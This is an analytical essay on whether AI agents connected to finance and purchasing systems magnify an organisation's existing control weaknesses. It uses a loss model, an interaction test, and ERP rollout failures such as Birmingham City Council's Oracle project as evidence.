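# Do AI agents amplify an organisation's existing control weaknesses?

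## What control weaknesses are, and what amplifying them would mean

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other systems over several steps, with limited human approval. Companies and public bodies now connect agents to their finance, purchasing and stock software, where the agents can match invoices, post entries to the accounts and write to suppliers. Most of these organisations already have weaknesses such as contradictory supplier records, access rights that nobody has reviewed, systems with no owner, and procedures known only to the people who carry them out.

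Standard-setters and consultancies warn that agents can multiply the errors that control weaknesses cause. If they are right, an organisation should repair its records and access rights before it gives an agent the power to act; otherwise, the repair can wait. Direct evidence on agents is still at an early stage. The closest large precedent is the rollout of enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which put whole organisations onto one shared set of records. "Amplify" can mean two things in this warning, and it has to be defined before any evidence can test the claim.

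### Controls and their failures in paying an invoice

Internal control means the rules, checks and divisions of duties an organisation uses to prevent errors and fraud, or to catch them in time. Most auditors start from the broader definition in *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013), published by COSO, a committee sponsored by five American accounting, finance and auditing associations. It describes a process, carried out by the board, managers and staff, that gives "reasonable assurance" that the organisation will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. Reasonable assurance is less than a guarantee, so a single missed error does not prove that a control is bad.

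The classic control for paying suppliers is the three-way match, in which the firm pays an invoice only if it agrees with the purchase order and the record of what arrived at the warehouse. This is a preventive control because it works before the money leaves. Firms can also use detective controls, which find mistakes afterwards, such as a monthly comparison of each supplier's statement with the firm's own ledger.

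A control weakness is a control that is missing, badly designed or not carried out. These three cases come from *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing financial controls issued by the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the United States. A firm with no three-way match has a missing control. If the match applies only to invoices above £10,000 and most invoices are for less, the control is badly designed. Staff who tick the box without opening the delivery record are not carrying out the control, even if the rule covers every invoice.

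In US financial reporting, a control weakness is serious enough to be called a material weakness if it leaves a reasonable possibility that the company's controls will miss a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to matter to a reader of the accounts. A manufacturer that spends half its revenue on suppliers and cannot tell which deliveries it has already paid for would probably have a material weakness. The definition requires only a reasonable possibility of an error, so a company can have such a weakness and still publish correct accounts.

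The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American executives report on their controls, and these reports showed how common different kinds of weakness were. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, found 261 companies that disclosed at least one material weakness between August 2002 and November 2004, and counted 493 deficiencies among them. The companies mostly attributed these to a shortage of accounting resources, such as too few qualified staff.

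One recurring type of weakness in that sample was a lack of segregation of duties, the rule that no single person or account may carry a sensitive transaction from start to finish. GAO's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office's rulebook for federal agencies, separates four jobs: authorising a transaction, processing and recording it, reviewing it, and handling the money or goods. For invoices, the person who adds a supplier to the system should not also approve payments to that supplier, because one dishonest employee could then invent a supplier and pay it.

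The defects that matter most for agents are latent defects, which are weaknesses that already exist but have caused little visible harm so far. Suppose a supplier changed banks two years ago, and someone created a new record with the new details but left the old one in the system. The clerk who pays that supplier knows to pick the newer record, so nothing has gone wrong, and nobody else knows about the risk.

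The idea comes from accident research. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) separates the active errors of front-line operators from latent failures, which are earlier decisions whose damage can "lie dormant for a long time" until a local event sets it off. The paper draws on an analysis of 180 event reports from nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, in which operators had initiated only about 8% of the 387 root causes. Figures like these cover only events that happened, so they do not measure how many latent defects remain for decades without hurting anyone.

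A clean history is therefore weak evidence that a control works. Similarly, PCAOB rules require auditors to test the control itself rather than infer that it works from the absence of errors in the accounts.

An ERP system runs finance, purchasing, payroll and stock on one shared set of records. When a warehouse worker books in a delivery of paper, the same entry raises the stock figure and allows the accounts department to pay the invoice, so a mistake in that entry affects both. Go-live is when an organisation starts running its real work on a new system.

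Older office automation uses software robots that follow fixed rules, such as copying a figure from one screen to another exactly as programmed. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes AI agents, by contrast, as models that plan, execute and adapt multi-step tasks towards a goal, often using outside tools. Their output is probabilistic, so an agent can be confidently wrong. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) gives an example from invoice processing, in which a single agent performs the three-way match. In a larger workflow, a coordinating agent assigns the matching, the research into discrepancies and the correspondence with the supplier to specialised agents, then passes the resolved case on for final approval.

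### A model of the loss

Four quantities are enough to show how an old defect could cost more once an agent arrives:

expected loss per week = actions × defect rate × (1 − catch rate) × cost per uncaught error

Actions are the invoices that the clerk or agent processes. The defect rate is the share of them that run into an existing defect, such as a faulty supplier record. The catch rate is the share of the resulting errors that a person or a check stops before they do harm. Because the terms multiply, neither faulty records nor missing checks cause harm on their own. The accidents Reason describes also have several causes, each necessary and none sufficient.

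In an illustrative case, a clerk handles 200 invoices a week, and 2% of them, or four, involve a faulty supplier record. The clerk catches 90% of the errors, so on average 0.4 a week get through. Each costs £500 in misdirected money and recovery work, so the expected loss is £200 a week.

An agent takes over and handles 2,000 invoices a week. The supplier file is as bad as before, so 40 of the invoices rely on a faulty record. The agent and the checks around it stop only half of these errors, so 20 get through and the loss is £10,000.

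That is a fiftyfold rise, with a factor of ten from volume and a factor of five from the lower catch rate, since the share of errors getting through rose from 10% to 50%. These multipliers are the same whichever change comes first, but the amounts in pounds are not. If volume rises first, it adds £1,800 and the lower catch rate adds a further £8,000. If the catch rate falls first, that adds £800 and the higher volume adds a further £9,000.

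If the agent replaces ten such clerks, the firm processes no more invoices than before. Its weekly loss still rises fivefold, from the £2,000 the ten clerks lost between them to £10,000, because the agent catches fewer faulty invoices. Volume adds to the loss only where the agent leads the organisation to do more than it used to, for instance by working through a backlog that nobody had time for. Speed can still matter at constant volume. GAO notes that a detective control is only as effective as the correction is timely, and an agent that clears a month of invoices in one afternoon leaves no days for anyone to notice the problem between the first faulty payment and the last.

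Catch rates are also easy to misread, because losses come from the share that gets through. A fall from 90% to 50% cuts the catch rate by a bit less than half but multiplies that share by five. A seemingly trivial fall from 99% to 95% also multiplies it by five. An organisation whose clerks catch nearly everything therefore has the most to lose, in proportion, from a small drop in its catch rate.

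Much of that catching isn't described in any manual. Richard Cook argues in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise on accidents, that practitioners block most of the failures that reach daily operations. A clerk who knows which of two supplier records to use is blocking failures in this way. When the clerk moves to other work, the catch rate can drop even though no written control has changed.

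But nothing in the model makes the catch rate fall. GAO considers automated controls generally more reliable than manual ones because they are less prone to human error, and an agent does not get bored. In the invoice example, the agent would have to catch 99% of the errors to hold the loss at £200 with ten times the volume. That is demanding, though software that compares three numbers might manage it. Its accuracy also depends on the data it checks those numbers against. PCAOB allows auditors some reliance on unchanged automated controls from one year to the next, but notes that such a control may depend on underlying tables and data, as an interest calculation depends on its table of rates. A program that checks a payment against the wrong supplier record will approve the wrong payment every time. Both bodies are also writing about controls in general, most of which follow fixed rules,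 so their confidence applies only partly to agents.

### Two meanings of "amplify"

Suppose another firm has a cleaner supplier file, where only 0.2% of invoices involve a faulty record. With the clerk, it loses £20 a week. With the agent, four invoices a week involve a faulty record, two errors get through, and the firm loses £1,000, again a fiftyfold rise.

The agent has multiplied both firms' losses by the same factor, so the weak firm still loses ten times as much as the sound one. But the gap between their losses has grown from £180 a week to £9,000.

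The claim that agents amplify weaknesses can mean that the weak firm's losses grow by a larger multiple than the sound firm's, which is false here, or that they grow by more pounds, which is true. The first question is whether weak controls change what the agent does. The second is about consequences, and it is the one a finance director has to answer. Suppose the agent saves either firm £5,000 a week in labour. The sound firm's losses rise by £980, leaving it £4,020 better off, while the weak firm's rise by £9,800, leaving it £4,800 worse off. Although losses grow by the same multiple in both firms, it makes sense only for the sound firm to use the agent.

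The case for repairing records first therefore does not depend on weak firms being a special case. Cutting the supplier file's defect rate from 2% to 0.2% is worth £180 a week while the clerk does the work and £9,000 a week once the agent does. A clean-up that was never worth its cost can become worth it when the agent goes live, purely because more errors get through. This argument does not hold if the agent catches errors as well as the clerk did and the volume stays the same.

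### Three rival claims

The most modest claim is that agents scale every firm's errors by the same factor. COSO's 2026 guidance leans towards this view, warning that automation can scale errors and bias as readily as quality and efficiency, and that automated posting can amplify the impact of configuration errors and misclassifications. KPMG likewise warns that, because of agents' speed and coordination, a mistake in one task can cascade through the rest of the reporting process. These are reasoned warnings from people who know the work, but neither document offers measurements or compares well-run firms with badly run ones. On this view the two firms in the example are typical, and the firm that starts with more errors sees a larger increase because the same factor applies to both.

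A stronger claim is that weak firms suffer disproportionately, with losses that grow by a larger multiple as well as a larger amount. For this to happen, the weakness must change something in the model besides the defect rate, most obviously the catch rate. In a sound firm, the purchase order, delivery record and supplier file are generally accurate, so an agent that compares them has a real chance of finding an error in one of them. In a weak firm, the records it would check against are wrong as well. Suppose the agent in the sound firm stops 80% of errors while the agent in the weak firm still stops half. The sound firm's losses then rise twentyfold, to £400 a week, while the weak firm's rise fiftyfold.

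Reason's account of accidents leads to the same result. He argued that the more latent failures a system holds, the more likely it is that some of them will combine with a trigger to cause an accident. If a loss requires two defects together, a firm with two defects has one possible pair and a firm with ten has forty-five, so harm can grow much faster than the number of defects. Whether business systems behave this way needs to be tested, because most pairs may be harmless. A faulty supplier record and a missing approval in payroll, for example, would not affect the same transaction. *When AI agents interact with each other* (de Boer, 2026), written for PwC Netherlands, puts the claim more positively, saying that mature control environments often let organisations scale up AI faster, but it gives no data for this.

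The remaining claim is that agents add new weaknesses whatever the state of the firm's existing controls. KPMG lists five potentially novel risks, including agents that staff create across the organisation without a central inventory, and workflows that combine several people's duties in one process. It also describes how one flaw in a model can affect every agent running on it at once, so an agent that reviews another agent's payments may miss the same errors. This problem has no close counterpart among human staff. De Boer gives the example of a purchasing process in which one agent analyses demand, another researches suppliers and another negotiates the contract. Each works correctly and nobody breaches an access rule, but the finished contract can still give too little weight to compliance clauses that the company wanted.

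KPMG's list, however, mixes existing defects with new ones. Errors that cascade faster may well have existed before the agent, while a flaw in a shared model is new. Here, amplification means that deploying the agent increases the loss from a defect that already existed. Defects introduced with the agent can also cause financial losses, but repairing the supplier file beforehand would not have prevented them.

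All three could be partly true of the same agent. But they imply different patterns in the figures, which a fairly simple statistical test can distinguish.

### The interaction test

An interaction effect is a statistical result in which the effect of adopting a technology depends on how weak the organisation already was. Researchers usually look for one by fitting an equation of this form to data on many firms:

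outcome = b0 + b1·adoption + b2·weakness + b3·adoption×weakness

The outcome might be the weekly loss. Adoption is 1 for a firm with an agent and 0 otherwise, and weakness is 1 for a weak firm and 0 for a sound one. In the invoice example, the sound firm with a clerk loses £20, which is b0. Adopting the agent raises its loss by £980, which is b1. Weakness without an agent adds £180, which is b2. These add up to £1,180, but the weak firm with an agent loses £10,000, so b3 is the remaining £8,820.

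So b3 is the £9,800 the agent adds to losses in a weak firm minus the £980 it adds in a sound one. If b3 is zero, the agent adds the same number of pounds in both kinds of firm.

Researchers often run the same equation on the logarithm of the loss instead. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original figures, so b3 then compares multipliers. Both firms in the example saw a fiftyfold rise, so b3 is zero. The same four losses give a large interaction on one scale and none on the other, and both calculations are correct.

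The table shows the pattern we would expect if each claim were true. For the claim about new weaknesses, it shows the purest case, where the agent doesn't change the old losses but adds five uncaught mistakes of its own a week, worth £2,500, in each firm.

| Claim | Sound firm, clerk → agent | Weak firm, clerk → agent | b3 in pounds | Weak firm's multiplier ÷ sound firm's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents scale every firm's errors alike | £20 → £1,000 | £200 → £10,000 | £8,820 | 1 |
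| Weak firms suffer disproportionately | £20 → £400 | £200 → £10,000 | £9,420 | 2.5 |
| Agents add new weaknesses everywhere | £20 → £2,520 | £200 → £2,700 | £0 | 0.11 |

A study that measures losses only in pounds would struggle to separate equal scaling from disproportionate harm, because both give a large positive b3. A study that measures them only in proportions can separate the two, but it might find "no interaction" when weak firms are losing thousands of pounds more than sound ones. In the bottom row the proportional result is even reversed, with the sound firm's loss growing 126-fold and the weak firm's 13.5-fold, because the sound firm's loss was almost zero to begin with.

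The same problem arises with yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a company had to correct its published accounts. Suppose adopting AI agents raises the chance of a correction from 1% to 2% in firms with sound controls and from 10% to 18% in firms with weak ones. The increase in weak firms is larger in percentage points (8 versus 1) but proportionally smaller (1.8 times versus 2 times).

Choosing a scale is easier than isolating the effect of control weaknesses, because real firms differ in other ways too. Ge and McVay found that companies disclosing material weaknesses tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others. Any of these differences could make a new technology go badly regardless of a firm's controls, and an analysis that didn't account for them would wrongly attribute their effects to b3. Firms also choose whether to adopt agents. A company may buy an agent because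 its invoice process is in trouble, or hold back for the same reason, and either choice would bias the comparison.

Weakness is also hard to measure. After controlling for size, complexity and profitability, Ge and McVay found that clients of large audit firms were more likely to report a material weakness, perhaps because those auditors looked harder. Disclosed weaknesses therefore depend partly on who searched for them. The search also has to happen before the agent is deployed. Reason worried that his own theory would be worthless if people could identify latent failures only by looking back from a particular accident. A firm that checks its supplier records after an agent has paid the wrong accounts will always find some faulty ones, but so would a firm where nothing went wrong, if it looked.

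## What was already wrong before the worst ERP rollouts

Several ERP rollouts have gone so badly that governments, auditors or the companies themselves had to explain what happened. Their explanations help separate weaknesses that existed before the rollout, which it could have amplified, from those it created.

The fullest recent account concerns Birmingham City Council, one of Europe's largest local authorities. In April 2022 the council moved its finance, purchasing, HR and payroll work onto Oracle Fusion, a cloud-based ERP system, and for more than two years afterwards it could not properly control its finances. Its external auditor, Grant Thornton, issued a 66-page report on the failure in February 2025. The auditor used its legal power to report publicly on matters it considers important enough, and the council had to call a meeting to consider the findings (Birmingham City Council,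 *Notice of Public Interest Report*, 2025).

### There before the project

Birmingham had used SAP's ERP system since 1999 and had altered it over the years to suit the way its departments worked. Capita, an outsourcing company, hosted the system from 2006. SAP then announced that it would stop supporting the old version, and in July 2019 the council said it would switch to Oracle, according to Computer Weekly's *Auditor* (2025). A month later the council ended its contract with Capita and took on more than 300 of Capita's staff, most of whom were not Oracle specialists.

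Birmingham City Council budgeted about £19m, with only £1m for contingencies, and planned to go live in February 2021, according to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*. It expected to save £10.9m by 2031/32. By January 2026 its forecast for the whole programme had reached £144m, according to Computer Weekly's *Birmingham Oracle project*, and other estimates run as high as £200m. Grant Thornton put the overspend against the original budget at £90m or more, about eight times the expected saving.

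Birmingham City Council's records were already poor before it moved to Oracle. Commissioners sent by the government in 2023 to oversee the council later raised concerns about the quality of the data it had inherited and loaded into Oracle. They warned that missing, inaccurate and duplicated records would make a replacement system fail too, even with a good design and trained users, according to Computer Weekly's *Why did IT suppliers allow Birmingham City Council to go live* (2025). The council has called the poor data a major failing of the first rollout.

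Neither of them gave an error rate, so Birmingham's defect rate is unknown. But the timing fits a latent defect, since the faulty records came from the old system and financial control broke down after the move. Staff who knew which SAP records to avoid may not have recognised them in Oracle. Go-live changed so much else at the same time, though, that nobody can say how much of the damage the records caused.

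Bad data also remained a problem after the first project. In January 2026, almost four years after go-live, Grant Thornton's Thomas Foster told councillors that the process for documenting data standards and preparing data for migration was still not well established, particularly in finance.

The council's weak management goes back further. Tambini (2024), one of the commissioners, wrote that outsiders had been monitoring the council for about ten years, against "a background of failed improvement activity". Grant Thornton had also reported high turnover among senior officers before it examined the Oracle project.

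The auditors found a culture in which either nobody welcomed bad news or officers felt uncomfortable giving it. This culture is harder to date, because they attributed it only to the council "at that time". Birmingham Conservatives' *Response to the Public Interest Report* (2025), a page from the council's opposition party, quotes the auditors' view that delays, rising costs and upcoming elections had pushed staff to report good news. The project may therefore have caused some of the reluctance to report bad news.

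### Made by the project

Birmingham City Council originally planned to use Oracle's standard functions and change its own processes to match, but it ended up altering Oracle to fit the processes. Many other organisations had already used the standard functions, while the altered ones had to work for the first time at the council. The old processes weren't necessarily bad, and had run on SAP for two decades, but they became expensive when the council tried to reproduce them in different software.

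The council also began without a proper business case or governance arrangements, and its attempts to fix both during the project were not enough, according to Computing's *Catastrophic Birmingham City Council Oracle Fusion deployment went live*. The auditors found that a strong design authority, a group with the power to accept or refuse changes to the system, was either absent or ineffective. Requests for changes were still coming in when the system went live. Mark Stocks, who led the audit, told councillors that "nobody took ownership" of the project.

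The council had few people who knew Oracle, so it relied on its suppliers. Insight UK and Evosys were to build the system, Socitm Advisory was to manage the programme, and Egress was to move the data. The Stack's extracts from the audit show that the council used the suppliers' own tools and methods, and had neither the staff nor the skill to check their quality. This lack of review was an ordinary control weakness, and it applied to every part of the build.

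Users were introduced to the system late, and the auditors described them as "unprepared and unequipped" at go-live. Untrained users make more mistakes and are also worse at noticing other people's, because they don't yet know what a normal entry looks like.

Foster said that the team had tested many areas, including payroll, which it had marked as a key risk, but had not finished testing. Some important areas lower down the risk list went untested. Ranking risks is a sensible way to use limited testing time, but it only works if the ranking is right and testers eventually reach the lower-ranked areas.

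### Known and ignored at go-live

Most of the visible damage came from a defect in bank reconciliation, which matches each transaction on the bank statement to an entry in the organisation's own ledger. It is a detective control because the statement and the ledger stop agreeing if a clerk records a receipt against the wrong account or someone takes money without recording it.

Oracle's standard module could not handle bank files that mixed payments from Birmingham City Council's debtors with other receipts. Computer Weekly's *How poor IT project management failed Birmingham Oracle implementation* reports that a 2019 presentation, three years before go-live, described this problem and two possible workarounds, a lot of manual work or an add-on built by Evosys.

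Closer to the date, officers wrote that they were struggling with the bank reconciliation system, and some parts of the general ledger, the council's central record of its accounts, were reported as untestable. The team had not switched on customisations for paying suppliers and collecting debts. All the suppliers still advised the council to go live, but with caveats that Stocks said officers should have looked into.

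The auditors, Grant Thornton, judged that the steering committee approved the launch without properly understanding the level of risk, although the programme team knew of risks and had not adequately dealt with them. The committee could miss these risks because of how they were reported. Local Government Lawyer's *Auditors highlight poor oversight and reporting at city council* (2025) quotes the auditors' finding that progress reports left risks out of the key messages and put them in the detail, with overly optimistic plans for dealing with them. The auditors also thought that senior officers and suppliers had reputations and budgets to protect, which probably made them reluctant to challenge one another.

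The word "ignored" describes some people better than others. According to a manager's notes seen by Computer Weekly, the programme manager and steering committee could not be swayed from the April date. But that manager, and the anonymous insider who said the system went live "despite all the warnings", have an obvious interest in having been right. The 2019 presentation is stronger evidence because it dates from before anyone knew how the project would end.

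Elected councillors heard even less. The auditors found no report to the cabinet or any committee from the start of 2022 to March 2023 that clearly set out the difficulties. They said councillors could still have used indirect sources of information to challenge officers, and some councillors say they did. According to Computer Weekly's *Who takes responsibility?*, councillor Lee Marsham told a council meeting that senior officers had brushed off a colleague on the audit committee who had asked the right questions. The committee's former chair said the Centre for Governance and Scrutiny had told him that the committee could credibly claim to have been misled.

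Earlier scrutiny after go-live might not have saved much. Say's *Auditor's report highlights failings in Birmingham City Council ERP programme* reports that the auditors thought the system's problems were so fundamental that the council would probably still have had to implement it again. Postponing the April 2022 launch would have cost far less than the second attempt, which in January 2026 the council planned to launch that July or September.

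After go-live, staff had to match many transactions by hand. The insider told Computer Weekly that the council held back thousands of supplier payments and could not collect money by direct debit. Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, cited council papers showing a backlog of 70,000 errors between the council's cash records and its bank accounts. By April 2024 the manual work was thought to cost £250,000 a month.

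The council also lost much of its protection against fraud because, as Computing reported, it could not reliably account for its income and spending. A fraudulent mismatch would be hard to pick out among 70,000 honest ones waiting to be resolved. This exposure is not evidence of theft, but the same accounting failure would make any theft difficult to measure.

There is no reason to think that Oracle increased the number of payments the council handled. In the loss model, the main change was a lower catch rate, because a control that used to find errors had stopped working. But the faulty module came with the project, so only the part of the loss caused by old problems, such as bad records or managers who didn't want to hear bad news, counts as amplification. The audit gives no figure for that part.

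### Oracle and the council's bankruptcy

In September 2023 Birmingham City Council issued two section 114 notices, the formal admission that an English council cannot balance its budget. The council cited the cost of equal pay claims, according to an article in The Conversation. How much its Oracle system contributed to the shortfall is disputed.

Grant Thornton called Birmingham City Council's Oracle rollout a "contributory factor" in the council's financial position, but not a fundamental one. Its 2023 statutory recommendations, *Birmingham City Council External Audit 2020-21 to 2023-24*, describe several problems that Birmingham faced at once, each big enough to cause serious trouble for any other council. Grant Thornton (2024) later compared Oracle's cost of roughly £100m with the £1.2bn of support the council had requested.

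Audit Reform Lab takes the opposite view. *Value for money and accountability* (Brackley and Leaver, 2024) argues that Oracle is the more likely explanation of the council's problems. A member of the group argued in The Conversation that equal pay had provided cover for the IT failure. The group also objected to the remedy, including £149m of budget cuts and £500m of asset sales, because the council had no reliable accounts to base them on.

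The £100m figure supports Grant Thornton's position only if software cost is the right measure, because it leaves out money the council failed to collect. Fred Grindrod, the former audit committee chair, said that without working reconciliation "we couldn't accurately collect council tax or business rates", and another councillor blamed Oracle for a £141m shortfall in business rates. Some of that shortfall would surely have existed anyway, since businesses also fail to pay for other reasons.

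Both parties also have something at stake. Grant Thornton was defending its own audit work, and Marsham pointed out that the firm had told the council in March 2023 that Oracle was not a significant risk. Grant Thornton replied that auditors are not responsible for putting in a council's financial systems. Councillors have said that officers didn't give the firm the full facts. Brackley and Leaver were outsiders without access to the confidential records. Tambini, who had access as a commissioner, said their draft contained inaccuracies.

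The argument is unlikely to be settled soon, because the best evidence would be reliable accounts for 2022 onwards, and the rollout is the reason Birmingham's council struggled to produce them. Broken controls can cause losses and also destroy the records needed to measure them, so the failure probably cost more than is known.

### Four other failures

Queensland Health, which ran public hospitals in the Australian state of Queensland, switched to a new payroll system in March 2010 and then paid thousands of its roughly 80,000 staff wrongly or not at all. In its 2013 report, a commission of inquiry led by the retired judge Richard Chesterman put the total cost at about A$1.2bn and blamed unwarranted urgency and a lack of diligence among state officials.

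Queensland was in a hurry because the supplier of its old payroll software had stopped supporting it before the project began. The pay rules were also old and very complicated, and officials never specified exactly how the new system had to handle them. Testers found defects before the launch, but the project board accepted a plan to manage them afterwards, so Queensland, like Birmingham, went live with known problems.

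Canada's federal government launched its Phoenix pay system in two waves in early 2016, covering about 290,000 employees. By mid-2017, more than 150,000 of them had unresolved pay problems. Michael Ferguson, the country's auditor general, called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight in his spring 2018 report. The executives in charge had removed functions, cut back testing and cancelled a pilot to stay within their budget and timetable. When they briefed their deputy minister, they left out serious problems they knew about.

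Phoenix also shows how an organisation can become worse at catching errors before its new system has proved itself. The government had moved pay work from many departments to one centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick, and eliminated about 1,200 pay adviser positions. The planned savings depended on those cuts. The advisers had worked with an ageing system that needed a lot of human help, and they were the people most likely to notice that somebody's overtime looked wrong.

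Target Canada, by contrast, had no old records to inherit. The American retailer opened its first Canadian stores in March 2013 on a new SAP system, and staff rushed to enter details for tens of thousands of products. Joe Castaldo, who interviewed former employees for a 2016 investigation in *Canadian Business*, reported that only about 30% of the data was accurate, compared with 98% to 99% in Target's American operation. Wrong dimensions and other errors left goods stuck in warehouses while store shelves were empty. One former employee told Castaldo that nobody wanted to be the person who stopped the Canadian venture.

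In January 2015 Target announced that it would close all 133 of its Canadian stores, at an expected pre-tax loss of more than US$5bn. The data errors were only one reason, alongside poor store locations and prices that disappointed shoppers. The errors still show that bad data is not always inherited from the past. Target had good records and sound habits in the United States, but the deadline led to bad ones in Canada within months.

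Of the companies here, only Revlon, the cosmetics maker, reported a control weakness in the strict legal sense. In February 2018 it moved its factory in Oxford, North Carolina, to SAP, and then could not fill all its orders. Its annual report for that year disclosed a material weakness connected with the rollout and put the lost sales at about US$64m. But the disclosure came a year later, so it can't show whether the controls were weak before the move.

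### Rollouts that went better

East Sussex County Council chose the same software as Birmingham but introduced it in phases. At a January 2026 meeting, officers told councillors that all the first-phase modules were live and that the finance team had received them well. The second phase had moved into normal running, and ownership had passed from the project to support (East Sussex County Council, *Audit Committee Oracle Subgroup*, 2026).

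The council also kept to the rule that Birmingham abandoned. It called its approach "adopt not adapt" and planned to follow it in the third phase, using lessons from the first two. That phase would affect every employee and include payroll, so the council planned a parallel run before the switch, calculating the same pay on the old and new systems and comparing the results. This catches errors while the old system is still paying people.

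The evidence that phasing worked in East Sussex is much thinner than the evidence against Birmingham. Most of it comes from the chief operating officer's updates to councillors, and senior officers gave Birmingham's councillors encouraging updates too. It is more persuasive that the finance modules were in daily use and that the council had found an owner for the second phase. Payroll, which failed in Queensland and Canada, was still to come, and councillors had discussed how complex its data was. The documents show at most that phasing had gone well so far, on the easier parts.

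Other councils had more trouble with Oracle. The Vale of Glamorgan in Wales used Evosys, the same firm that worked on Birmingham's system. The Vale's system went live in April 2023, two years late, and cost much more than its business case had set out, according to Vale of Glamorgan Council's *Oracle Fusion Implementation*. A review afterwards produced 38 priority actions, in areas including project management and testing.

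Sandwell Council in the English Midlands bought its Oracle licences in October 2019 and still had not gone live when Grant Thornton reviewed its programme in the autumn of 2023. The review covered testing, data migration, training and launch plans, much the same subjects the firm later investigated in Birmingham. Unlike Birmingham, Sandwell could still act on the findings before its staff depended on the system.

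A two-year delay is embarrassing, but it is a much smaller loss than the one Birmingham suffered. Stocks told Birmingham's councillors that he encourages clients to delay until all the testing is done. Delay doesn't guarantee success, though, since Birmingham's own go-live was already 14 months late.

### The cases side by side

The table below shows what is known about each case. A dash means the sources above don't clearly show whether that defect was present.

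| Case | Data | Ownership | Process | Testing | Suppressed warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham, 2022 | Poor records inherited from SAP | "Nobody took ownership" | Oracle altered to fit old processes | Incomplete, parts of ledger untestable | Risks left out of key messages, councillors not told |
| Queensland Health, 2010 | – | Lack of diligence among officials | Complex pay rules, requirements never pinned down | Known defects accepted at launch | – |
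| Phoenix, Canada, 2016 | – | Failure of oversight | Functions removed, pay advisers cut | Reduced, pilot cancelled | Deputy minister not told of serious problems |
| Target Canada, 2013 | About 30% accurate, created by the project | – | Product entry rushed | – | Staff reluctant to stop the launch |
| Revlon, 2018 | – | – | Weak controls around the rollout | – | – |
| Vale of Glamorgan, 2023 | – | – | Weak project planning | Testing capability criticised | – |
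| East Sussex, phases 1 and 2 | Payroll data complex, phase still ahead | Passed to the support side | "Adopt not adapt" | Parallel payroll runs planned | – |

Only two of the five failures show clear evidence of bad data, the defect most often mentioned in warnings about AI agents, and in Target's case the project created it. In Birmingham, Queensland and Canada, the launch went ahead despite known problems. Of the weaknesses that could have predated the projects, the cases best support two in management, which are unclear responsibility and difficulty getting bad news to someone who could act on it. These weaknesses allow other defects to reach launch. Even if Birmingham's council had poor records, honest reporting would have given it a chance to find out before its April 2022 launch.

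The pattern is suggestive, but we can't use it to estimate the odds of failure. These cases are famous because they failed, and we can't learn from them how many organisations had the same defects and avoided failure.

Poor data can be common among ERP disasters without having caused them. Suppose 1,000 organisations install an ERP system, 900 of them with poor data, and 30 suffer a disaster. Investigators who study only those 30 find that 27 had poor data. But the disaster rate is 3% both for organisations with poor data (27 of 900) and for those with good data (3 of 100), so poor data made no difference.

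Suppose instead that only 300 of the 1,000 had poor data. Then 9% of them failed (27 out of 300), compared with about 0.4% of the rest (3 out of 700), so poor data is associated with 21 times the risk of failure. The investigators' findings are the same in both versions. The difference is in the number of organisations with poor data that nobody investigated, and more detail about the 30 failures would not reveal that number.

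Defending its work, a Grant Thornton spokesperson said that other councils put in financial systems every year without auditors being involved and without the level of failure seen in Birmingham. That would make Birmingham unusual, but because auditors have no duty to examine these projects, there is little public record of the state of the other councils' data, testing or management.

Reason's worry about hindsight applies here too, since investigators look hardest after a failure. Documents written before go-live, like Birmingham's 2019 presentation, aren't distorted by people remembering their doubts as clearer than they were, but they are still subject to selection. Plenty of successful projects must also have had a missing function listed as a risk on a slide, followed by a workaround that worked.

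The cases are much better evidence of how rollouts go wrong than of how often they do. Birmingham's records show step by step how a council can know about a broken control for three years and still go live with it. To find out whether weak organisations are more likely to end up in that position, and by how much, researchers need samples that include the rollouts nobody wrote about.

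## Which preconditions predict ERP failure in large samples

*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) covers 5,392 IT projects, ordinary as well as famous, that firms and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014 at a total cost of $56.5bn. Almost half came from federal agencies through freedom of information requests.

The researchers divided each project's actual cost by the estimate in its final business case, so a ratio of 1 means on budget. They had both figures for 4,677 projects. The median ratio was 1.0, and projects ran under budget about as often as over it. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects ran far over budget. The worst was a small workflow project budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

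The paper gives the ERP share of these projects as 19% in its text, but its breakdown by type counts 1,612 of the 4,677, or about 34%. In that breakdown, ERP projects had a mean ratio of 1.3, the lowest of any type, and a median of 0.9, so at least half cost less than their estimate. *Corporate governance and ERP implementation success in the large U.S. companies*, a master's thesis by Cai (2016), repeats a much worse figure from 1998, that about 90% of ERP implementations are late or over budget. That figure also counts delays, so both could be right, but it is a poor guide to what a typical project costs.

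The ratio also covers only the cost of the project and leaves out later running costs. Target Canada's lost sales, for example, would not appear in a software budget.

### The size of the worst overruns

Among projects that cost more than twice their estimate, the overruns follow a power law, a curve on which extreme values are far more common than on the familiar bell curve. If x is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, the fitted curve is:

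density of x = 0.65 × (x ÷ 2)^−2.3, for x above 2

The exponent, 2.3, sets how quickly large overruns become rare. On this curve, 41% of the projects that reach twice their budget go on to reach four times, 12% reach ten times and 5% reach twenty times. Actual projects exceeded ten times their budget more often than the curve implies.

Of the 4,677 IT projects, 495 (about 10.6%) cost more than double their estimate. The 2022 paper puts the figure at 26.5% of observations, which is easy to misread as a share of all projects. *Author's clarification* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2023) explains that the 26.5% is a share of the 1,870 projects that went over budget.

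An exponent of 2.3 also means that the variance, the usual measure of spread, is undefined. The variance depends on the average of x², which we find by multiplying x² by the density and adding up the result over every possible overrun. That product is proportional to x^−0.3, which shrinks too slowly for the average to settle. The average is about 107 if we count only ratios up to 100, about 570 up to 1,000, and about 2,900 up to 10,000, growing roughly fivefold with each tenfold extension of the range. The mean does settle, at about 8.7 for projects in this group, because x times the density is proportional to x^−1.3, which shrinks fast enough.

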